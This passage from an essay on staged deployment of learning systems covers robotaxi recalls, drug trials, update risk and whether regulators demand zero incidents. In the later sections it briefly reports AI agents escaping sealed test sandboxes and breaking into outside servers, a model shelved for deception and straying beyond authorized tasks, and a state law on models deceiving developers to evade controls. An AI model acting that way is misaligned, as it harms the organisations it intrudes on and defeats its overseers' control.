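But the initial confidence could be misplaced. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how wrong an assessment before operation can be. Regulators had certified the aircraft through a thorough process based on decades of experience, but two crashed, killing 346 people. Developers of learning systems have much less experience, so a claim of 90% confidence needs a good argument to support it.

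The quality of the record matters as well. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a car must brake. In their example, it makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions. Two are unnecessary interventions and two are failures to intervene. If the log records only the total number of mistakes, an assessor can't tell how many were of the more dangerous kind. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can end up dangerously optimistic.

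### When each update changes the system

So far we have assumed that the system entering the next stage is the same one that earned the record. This is rarely true of systems that learn. Some learn between releases, when engineers retrain the software on recent experience, test the result and send it to the whole fleet. Cursor does this with its coding model as often as every five hours. Other systems change while in use. A personal assistant might save notes about past tasks or revise its own instructions. The robots in *Learning While Deploying* combine both approaches by pooling experience from real work to improve one shared policy.

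Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of an old version's record carries over to a new one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor had 90% confidence in it beforehand. The requirement for the new version then depends on how sure the assessor is that the update did not make the car less safe.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
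|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo's fleet would take about five weeks to drive 19 million miles. If a company with a fleet that size updated its software every month, it would never finish checking one version before replacing it. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

The last row is strange, because a car with no history would need only 69 million miles if the assessor had 90% confidence in it. An assessor who is 80% sure that an update did no harm has not specified how bad it might be if it did. For the remaining 20%, the method assumes that the old version was excellent and the new one is just bad enough to fail. A longer clean record for the old version makes that combination more plausible, so it can increase the number of miles the new version needs. Zhao and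 colleagues argue against simply discarding the old evidence, though comparing the results with and without it may be informative. A company therefore needs a specific reason to trust each update, such as the change being confined to one well-understood component.

An update that repairs a fault deserves the same scrutiny. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, citing earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, that after a failure is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero.

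Waymo's trouble with school buses supports this advice. Its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, so the company updated its software and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the violations continued and that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is now investigating. Waymo's excellent injury record didn't reveal this problem because illegally passing a school bus usually injures nobody.

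Small risks from updates also add up. If each update independently has a 1% chance of making a system less safe, the chance that at least one does is about 11% after 12 updates and 41% after 52. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that improve themselves, warns that a safety bound for one round of improvement is not a lifetime guarantee.

It also warns against using the same test to choose an update and to judge it. If 20 useless updates each have a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A company should therefore keep some tests that it never uses to choose updates. It can also leave part of its fleet on the old version. If both versions start having more accidents in the same month, the weather is a more likely cause than the update.

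Other recent papers examine what to check before each update. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) compares a personal assistant's proposed instructions with those in use, which helps identify new failures. It also tests the proposed instructions for failures that both versions share, since an update could otherwise pass just by being no worse than a bad predecessor.

A safety certificate can also stop being valid when the task changes, even if the software stays the same. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes experiments in which agents proposed programs and the requirements changed partway through. Rechecking programs against the new requirements before deploying them improved safety by 30.6 percentage points compared with relying on old certificates. In 123 of 132 cases where the agents had selected an unsafe program, they had already proposed one that passed the new checks. But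 some programs that passed still failed on new combinations of events, so rechecking doesn't replace a cautious first stage.

### How drug trials increase the dose

Medicine has used staged exposure for decades. In a phase I trial of a cancer drug, doctors look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. A traditional design, known as "3+3", works as follows.

1. Three patients receive a low dose.
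2. If none of them has a severe side effect, the next three receive a higher dose.
3. If one of them does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of those three has a severe side effect.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have severe side effects, the trial stops increasing the dose, and doctors normally recommend a lower one.

A clean result in three patients proves very little. The rule of three is too rough for such small numbers, but solving (1 − *p*)³ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of 63% on the rate of severe side effects. The design works because the dose rises in small steps and the stopping rule applies at each one. If the true rate at a dose is 10%, the trial has a 91% chance of moving to a higher dose. That chance falls to 49% at a rate of 30%, and to 17% at a rate of 50%.

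The trial accepts some harm. Newer designs often set a target rate of severe side effects between about 20% and 33%, since a cancer drug weak enough to have none would probably do little against the tumour. This is acceptable because the patients are usually seriously ill, have agreed to take part and might benefit. Pedestrians haven't agreed to take part in a delivery robot's tests, so those tests can't use the same target rate, even if they can use the same method. The drug also stays the same from one group of patients to the next, while a robot that retrains itself between stages changes.

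Trials also show why a stage has to last long enough for harm to appear. In London in 2006, doctors gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers at intervals of about ten minutes. All six became critically ill but survived. If the doctors had waited a day after giving the first dose, only one person would have been harmed. Trials of new types of drug now commonly leave such a gap.

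### What recent releases revealed

Avride, which runs robotaxis in Texas, kept an operator in the driver's seat as a precaution. It began carrying passengers in Dallas in December 2025. By May 2026, NHTSA had identified 16 crashes involving Avride's fleet of about 200 cars, all with an operator supervising and one with an alleged minor injury (*Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness*, 2026). Cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic and hit stationary objects.

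The stage therefore revealed problems with both the car and the precaution. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride states that its cars could swerve too suddenly for the operator to intervene. The report covers 223 vehicles and refers to 21 incidents. Avride had finished installing the main fixes by 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened, but didn't conclude until August that the fault called for a formal recall. According to The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, the company said its incidents had steadily declined relative to mileage. Again, outsiders would need the mileage to check this.

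Waymo's expansion onto freeways showed that its software could fail to recognize closed ramps and construction zones. Cars drove past closure signs into such zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In June 2026 the company recalled almost 4,000 vehicles but continued normal service on surface streets, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Because freeways were a separate stage, Waymo could respond to the problem there without stopping service elsewhere.

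Tesla started commercial service with its Cybercab on 3 September 2026, with a few cars in Austin and plans to add vehicles and places gradually. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody on board can take over in the usual way. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards. Starting small limits the possible harm, but outsiders may not learn much from it. According to Understanding AI, Tesla has redacted almost all the important details from its earlier robotaxi crash reports, including the descriptions of what happened.

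AI developers can also stop before the first public stage. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The problems reportedly included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. By shelving the model, OpenAI avoided exposing the public to its known faults. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

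Anthropic instead divided access by type of user. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. This keeps the riskier version away from most people who might misuse it, but also from legitimate researchers who don't have approval. A clean year for Fable would be evidence about the model with its safeguards on, and one for Mythos would be evidence about a selected group of users, so neither would show how much harm Mythos would do if anyone could use it.

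## Whether regulators in practice demand zero incidents

A company that releases a system in stages has to decide what record of incidents would make it stop, and so do regulators. Developers often complain that regulators will stop a release over a single incident. Whether that complaint is fair depends on what "zero" means, since people use the word in at least four ways.

Suppose a city announces that it wants zero collisions from its delivery robots. Zero is a legal standard if every collision breaks the law, however careful the operator was. It is a long-run target if the city hopes to reach it by 2040 and judges its policies by their progress. It is a trigger if every collision leads to a report and perhaps an investigation. The city might also have reasonable written rules but cancel the whole programme after the first ugly crash. Zero would then be a de facto rule that doesn't appear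 in the city's laws.

The best-known long-run target is Vision Zero, which Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997 with the aim that nobody should die or be seriously hurt on the roads. It is based on the premise that people will keep making mistakes, so road designers should make those mistakes survivable, for instance with barriers between opposing lanes. Sweden still allows driving, although around 200 people die on its roads each year. British policy starts from the same premise and aims for 65% fewer deaths and serious injuries by 2035, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Neither policy treats an individual crash as a breach.

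### Approving a driverless car

The broadest rules for driverless vehicles come from the UN's forum on vehicle standards, which approved two parallel texts in June 2026. One is a regulation that binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and the other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose whether to adopt (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU and Britain, voted for the template on 24 June (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The binding regulation isn't in force yet. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027, and it will fail if more than a fifth of them object.

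Under these rules, a manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent human. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the manufacturer needs an audited process for managing safety, credible tests (including virtual ones) and continuous monitoring after release. It presents its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

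The draft allowed some residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all precautions, and it set no numerical thresholds. But Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes a requirement in the draft that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this would make even a minor collision caused by the system a breach.

SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering standards body, offered a milder reading in May, under which a collision would lead to investigation and repair. If a car collided with something during the manufacturer's tests, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause. If the driving system had contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show before approval that it had dealt with the problem. Collisions after release would go through the monitoring process.

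The comparison with a human driver is flexible too. Under draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison, and no single approach is presumed to be better. This lets engineers choose a method that suits their system, but it also means there is no published limit on the number of crashes.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. A footnote suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

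At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo's fleet would drive about 200 million miles a year. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, that is eight million hours, for which the suggested limit corresponds to 0.8 deaths a year. By the rule of three, the manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show that it met the limit, which would take a fleet this size almost four years. No manufacturer could do that before release, and the regulation doesn't require it. The approval authority checks the safety case and runs tests. If it is satisfied, it treats the residual risk as acceptable, and the manufacturer remains responsible for safety.

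The detailed requirements also allow for collisions that no car could avoid. If another vehicle cuts in at a relative speed of 60 km/h, a car with belted passengers must avoid a collision only if the cut-in leaves more than 1.64 seconds before impact. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car travelling at 50 km/h could therefore hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h and still meet this requirement.

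### A real zero, in a car park

The clearest legal requirement of zero collisions applies to cars that park themselves. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, an automated valet parking system "shall avoid all collisions" with road users or obstacles in its path ahead. The exceptions for sudden cut-ins and hidden pedestrians don't apply.

This is feasible because the car can drive very slowly. The system is not allowed to exceed 30 km/h, and at that speed a car that brakes as hard as the 2022 regulation assumes needs about 8 metres to stop. At 5 km/h it needs about half a metre. A careful designer can therefore make the car slow down wherever a child might step out from between two vans. This adds a minute or two to the trip, and the car usually has no passengers, whereas the same rule would stop all traffic on a motorway.

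Even where regulators demand zero incidents, the manufacturer partly determines which incidents count, because it specifies the smallest road user that the system can detect and react to. The approval authority then tests the car with an object of that size in places such as the bottom of a ramp.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles designed to make driverless vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. In its June 2026 draft of those principles, the Department for Transport says it is "unrealistic to expect that AVs will have zero collisions", partly because automated vehicles may make mistakes that people wouldn't.

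The government could have chosen a stricter standard. In 2022 the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, proposed that a vehicle could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. The second option comes close to requiring zero at-fault crashes. The department chose the first, arguing that a competent and careful driver is already better than the average, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

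When the previous government consulted on the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted something more ambitious. In a later call for evidence, which the Department for Transport summarized alongside the draft, several respondents argued that the public expects far more of machines than of human drivers, as it does of railways and airlines. Others found the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk" too vague to use. One warned that early deployment might increase collisions and said the government should admit this openly.

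The department also considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, crash rates vary by type of road, and some police records are unreliable at the local level. Crash statistics would also arrive too late, since the minister has to authorize a vehicle before it has a driving record. The draft instead describes behaviour that examiners can test, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Once the vehicles are in service, the minister must publish an annual report on their performance.

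These are good reasons to avoid a numerical test before release, but weaker reasons to have no number afterwards, when data start to come in. A developer who reads the draft learns that some collisions are acceptable, but not how many would make it lose its authorization.

### What happens after a crash

The United States has no federal approval process for driving software. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, intervenes after a problem appears. Companies must report serious crashes, and NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. For driverless cars, a recall often means a software update. The earlier recalls of Waymo and Avride cars after repeated failures were typical in that neither ended the company's service.

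A single event can start an investigation. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Two federal agencies opened inquiries, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), but Waymo kept operating and later opened new services.

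Regulators have been less patient with recurring problems. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars blocking ambulances and driving into emergency scenes. In the letter, he called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and asked the companies for solutions within weeks, but he did not order any cars off the road.

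NHTSA also plans its first performance rules for automated driving. Morrison wants objective tests that tell a manufacturer "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He hopes to finish them before the end of President Trump's term. The agency has already proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that no human will drive. Its work to get more of these cars onto the road suggests that it does not expect zero incidents.

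The strongest evidence that regulators demand zero incidents in practice is the case of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and never restarted it. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

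The crash wasn't the only reason the programme ended. California had already made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet that August, after a collision with a fire engine. The department also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, saying Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this at first, but later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. So we can't tell whether a company with a cleaner record that had disclosed everything the next morning would have survived. Waymo's treatment after Santa Monica suggests it would have, although that crash was also much less gruesome.

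### What the EU's AI Act accepts

The EU's AI Act allows some risk from high-risk AI systems, which include software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Providers must reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but the Act doesn't set a number for what is acceptable. Its full requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

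These requirements also do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) describes. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028.

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident, investigate it and take corrective action. Serious incidents are those involving death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. A near miss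 generally doesn't count, so regulators may not learn about a robot that stopped just before a collision.

The Act also allows for experiments by requiring each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a legal arrangement in which a developer tests a product under a regulator's supervision. According to SCL, member states now have until 2 August 2027 to do this. (These sandboxes are different from the sealed computing environments that OpenAI's agents escaped.) A developer who follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith won't be fined for breaking the Act. The developer must still compensate anyone it harms, and the regulator can suspend the tests if it finds a serious risk that the developer can't reduce.

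Developers can also test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, normally for up to six months, renewable once for the same period. They generally need the informed consent of the people involved. People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. In learning theory terms, the law permits exploration where errors can be repaired and is meant to prevent it where they would be catastrophic. If a serious incident happens, the developer must fix the problem immediately or suspend the test until it does.

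### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect their models against attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 and soon faced a difficult case, because agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems during tests.

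The Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents as the first test of how the rules will be enforced. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The questions cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. This focus on precautions suggests that the break-ins prompted the inquiry but that its outcome will depend on how careful the companies were.

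*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a product is released, but not testing in real-world conditions. An escaped agent doesn't fit clearly into either category, because the developer meant to keep the test in a sealed environment but the servers the agent broke into were real.

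*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December. The Commission could open formal investigations that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Such a fine would be painful, but even the maximum would not by itself end either company's work.

### State laws that punish silence

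Two American states have passed laws that require developers to report safety incidents involving the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a general deadline of 72 hours.

Most of the incidents on California's list involve actual harm, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model, but one does not. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe (mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage). This violation involves no harm, so a rule based on injuries would miss the early warning it provides.

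California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each breach of the law. Breaches include failing to report an incident, making a false statement about the risks, and ignoring one's own published safety framework, but having an incident is not itself a breach. This seems right, because a developer fined for every incident would have a strong reason not to look for them, and Anthropic found its own break-ins only by searching its old records.

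### One in a billion

Aviation has the strictest numerical targets. American and European regulators classify a system failure on a large airliner as catastrophic if it would probably destroy the aircraft and kill many of those on board. They expect any such failure to have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour, and they require that no single failure can cause it. The limits are looser for less severe failures, at about one in ten million for hazardous ones and one in 100,000 for major ones.

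The figure of one in a billion comes from a simple calculation. When regulators developed it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these were due to faulty systems. That gives one in ten million. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the risk equally among them:

(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000.

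The aviation target began as a judgement about how many crashes were tolerable. Its total of one in ten million happens to match the EU's suggested figure for driverless vehicles, but the EU's figure is for individual deaths, and a single air crash can kill hundreds of people.

Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours by flying. By the rule of three, that would take three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for a thousand years. Engineers argue from the design instead. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This argument fails if one fault can disable both channels, as with the three sensors on the robot that hit the bus shelter. It also doesn't work for software, because two copies of a program make the same mistake. Regulators therefore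 don't ask for a failure probability for software. They require a more rigorous development process the more dangerous an error would be.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how far regulators can be from demanding zero incidents in practice. After the first crash, in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency instruction to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still allowed flights while Boeing worked on the software, and in hindsight it tolerated far too much risk. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after a second crash in March 2019, and the FAA let it return 20 months later.

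### Systems that keep learning

All these regimes assume to some extent that the system in service is the one the regulator or manufacturer checked. A system that keeps learning after deployment breaks that assumption, and regulators have dealt with this in very different ways.

| Regime | Learning after release |
|---|---|
| Airliners | In practice barred, since guidance covers only systems that have stopped learning |
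| Driverless vehicles in the EU | Possible, if the manufacturer documents it and identifies changed software |
| Medical devices in the US | Allowed within a plan that the regulator has authorized |
| High-risk systems under the AI Act | Allowed within limits fixed at the first assessment |
| Driverless cars in the US | No federal approval of updates, but possible recalls afterwards |

Aviation regulators are the most cautious. In its 2024 roadmap for AI, the FAA treats "learned" systems, which no longer change, and "learning" systems, which change in service, as different safety problems. European guidance has so far not covered learning in service. An airline can still benefit from experience, but the manufacturer has to retrain the system on the ground and get the new version approved.

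Cursor's coding model picked up a new fault in service when it learned to make invalid calls. Freezing a system between approvals prevents this, but it also delays repairs. If a fleet of delivery robots makes 1,500 deliveries a day, and an update that helps them recognize ice takes 90 days to approve, they will make 135,000 deliveries before they receive it. Until then, the operator has to keep them indoors on cold mornings or accept that some will slip.

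The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tries to avoid this delay with what it calls a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it clear authority for such plans in 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan together with the device, and it has three parts:

1. a description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make,
2. the methods it will use to develop, test and release them,
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks, and how it will limit the risks.

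If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For a program that looks for tumours in lung scans, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain it for new brands of scanner, provided each version finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. Under the plan, the manufacturer could not release a version that found only 89%. It also could not release one that looked for heart disease as well, however accurate it was, because the plan didn't mention heart disease.

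This resembles the methods that start from a known safe setting and work outwards, except that people draw the boundary beforehand. The boundary only excludes failures that the test can detect. If the test set contains 500 tumours but none of a rare, fast-growing kind, a new version could miss every tumour of that kind and still pass.

The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment "shall not constitute a substantial modification". Specifying those changes beforehand is easy for a program with one narrow task but very hard for a general assistant. The Act also requires providers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its future training data.

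Only one sentence in the EU's rules for driverless vehicles addresses "continuous learning algorithms", and it requires manufacturers that use them to document their data processing. The regulation doesn't prohibit such algorithms, but it requires a new software identification whenever a change alters a function that the approval covers. This is practical for an update every few months but not for a car that changes its driving every hour. The requirement may also miss some changes, because a vehicle that learned by storing memories could behave very differently while its software version stayed the same.

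Britain may go further and make some learning compulsory. Respondents to its call for evidence wanted vehicles to share what they learn across a fleet. The Department for Transport left such sharing out of the draft principles, but says authorization conditions can require companies to keep their vehicles up to date and share lessons. A UN working group is still drafting a reference document on AI in vehicles, due in June 2027 according to GlobalAutoRegs.

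Under the AI Act, providers can release and change general-purpose models without prior approval, but they must keep assessing and reducing risks as the models change. A company can retrain its model every five hours if it keeps up with that duty, though it is hard to see how anyone could reassess large-scale risks that often.

### How much truth there is in the complaint

The complaint that regulators demand zero incidents is mostly wrong as a description of the law. Outside the car park, these regimes accept that some risk will remain, and Britain's government has said in writing that collisions will happen. Developers are right that one serious incident usually brings paperwork, bad publicity and sometimes an inquiry. But this would happen under almost any sensible rule, because a regulator has to find out what happened before it can judge whether the risk is acceptable.

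The complaint that regulators demand zero incidents is stronger when applied to how they use their discretion. Words such as "unreasonable" and "acceptable" let a regulator set the limit after an incident, when there is a victim and video footage. Aviation has numerical limits, but they apply to aircraft design and didn't determine how many crashes should lead the FAA to ground the 737 MAX. A company with a single product can't rule out being treated like Cruise, so it may behave as if the limit were zero even though no regulator has said so. The evidence is limited because the UN regulation and the AI Act's high-risk rules have not yet applied to anyone, and most of what we know about enforcement comes from a few American cases.

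A regulator can also reasonably stop a newcomer after one incident, even if it would let a larger company carry on. Cruise had driven about five million miles without a driver by the time of its crash. One serious injury in that distance is statistically consistent with a rate as high as about one per million miles. Waymo had driven more than 170 million miles when its car hit the girl in Santa Monica, so one more crash barely changed the estimate of its risk. A regulator would have had far less evidence that Cruise was safe, so treating the two companies differently would not necessarily be inconsistent.

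## How much harm a learning system should be allowed

Most regulators accept some risk from AI systems without saying how much. Suppose a city council wants to specify how much risk it will accept from delivery robots that keep learning after release. One councillor proposes zero, so that the first injury ends the programme. Each of the four serious arguments for this proposal supports something slightly different from zero.

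### The case for zero tolerance

Some losses are irreparable. If a delivery robot knocks somebody into the path of a bus, making its software safer afterwards doesn't help that person. But if vans now make the same deliveries and kill two people a year, banning the robot lets those deaths continue. Irreparable loss is therefore a strong reason not to let a system learn by trial and error what kills people, but it does little to justify keeping a more dangerous alternative.

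Many of the people at risk also never agreed to it. Passengers choose to get into a robotaxi, but pedestrians just happen to be nearby. Pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, though, and requiring everyone's consent would close the roads. They can reasonably demand instead that a new system not add to the risk they already face. Some may even welcome driverless cars. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed them more favourably than regular drivers did. Still, the comparison with human drivers doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company that lets its system explore is using passers-by to gather information, which human drivers don't do.

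The harm may also fall on those who gain least. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines robotaxis that never kill their affluent passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians. About 7,500 of the roughly 40,000 people who die on American roads each year are pedestrians. Tripling that number gives about 22,600 deaths, so total deaths would fall by over 40% even though many more pedestrians would die. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes the same point about cyclists. This is a good objection to judging a system by its average alone, but the council could meet it by setting a separate limit for each group. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, wants systems to meet several minimum standards, not to be perfect. Because a system must meet every standard, a company couldn't make up for endangering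 pedestrians by protecting passengers.

Finally, firms may exploit any allowance. If the council permits ten injuries a year, a company may stop trying to prevent the first nine. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of research into industrial disasters. It describes standards that are easy to game and safety work that companies suppressed under business pressure, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

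However, a zero rule gives firms an even stronger reason to hide incidents, and many incidents are easy to miss. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) examined 36 publicly documented failures of AI and other automated systems. In 19 of them, no monitoring alert went off, and people found the failure only through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The sample leans towards serious cases that reached courts or the press, so the share among all failures could be quite different. But if close to half of all failures trigger no alert, a regulator needs its own audits more than it needs a stricter limit on harm.

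### Wildavsky's attack on "trial without error"

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that zero tolerance would make people less safe. Wildavsky (1979) set out the argument in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. (Saunders and colleagues' Atari paper has the same title.)

According to the letter, nobody can be sure how something new will turn out without trying it, so a rule against trials without guarantees would block anything new, and would have blocked the steam engine. Early models are rarely reliable and become safer because people find and fix their faults, so fewer trials would leave more faults undiscovered.

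Refusing one risk creates others. Expensive precautions use up resources that people could have used to recover from surprises, and they favour large organizations over small ones. If a few large organizations all respond in the same way, an unexpected danger does more damage. The cost of avoiding a technology can fall on the poor, for example through higher energy prices.

The weakest part of Wildavsky's argument is his claim that there is no learning without error. The braking controller in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* learned how strong its brakes were from thousands of stops, without ever hitting the wall. Learners can also learn from simulators, mentors and other people's accidents. Wildavsky's argument is stronger for dangers that give no evidence until after the choice, as in Heaven or Hell.

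Wildavsky also argues that it makes no sense to assess a risk and then add extra caution. A proper assessment has already weighted each outcome by how bad it is, so the extra caution counts the same harm twice. This is right if the probabilities are known, but for a new system they usually aren't. A safety margin then allows for errors in the estimate, as it did for the braking controller.

Even Wildavsky did not want to leave everything to trial and error. According to the letter, society would be overwhelmed if it dealt with every danger only afterwards, and it should guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous ones. In an earlier essay, *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accept that in a sufficiently precarious world we would have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". In a later book, *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky again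 accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. The disagreement with the councillor is therefore mainly about harm that people can recover from. Wildavsky admitted that the right balance wasn't obvious, and the letter gives no figures.

### What it costs to wait

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at RAND, estimated the harm caused by waiting. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (RAND, 2017) describes their model of American road deaths and compares two policies.

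| | Release when slightly safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Time until driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting therefore results in about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Early release saved more lives than waiting in most scenarios over the short term and in all of them over the long term. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the difference was thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

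Very little of this gain comes from the first cars. If cars that were 10% safer than human drivers drove 5% of all miles, they would prevent about 0.5% of deaths, or 185 a year out of 37,000. Most of the gain comes later, because cars released early improve and spread sooner. In the early-release scenario, they are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035.

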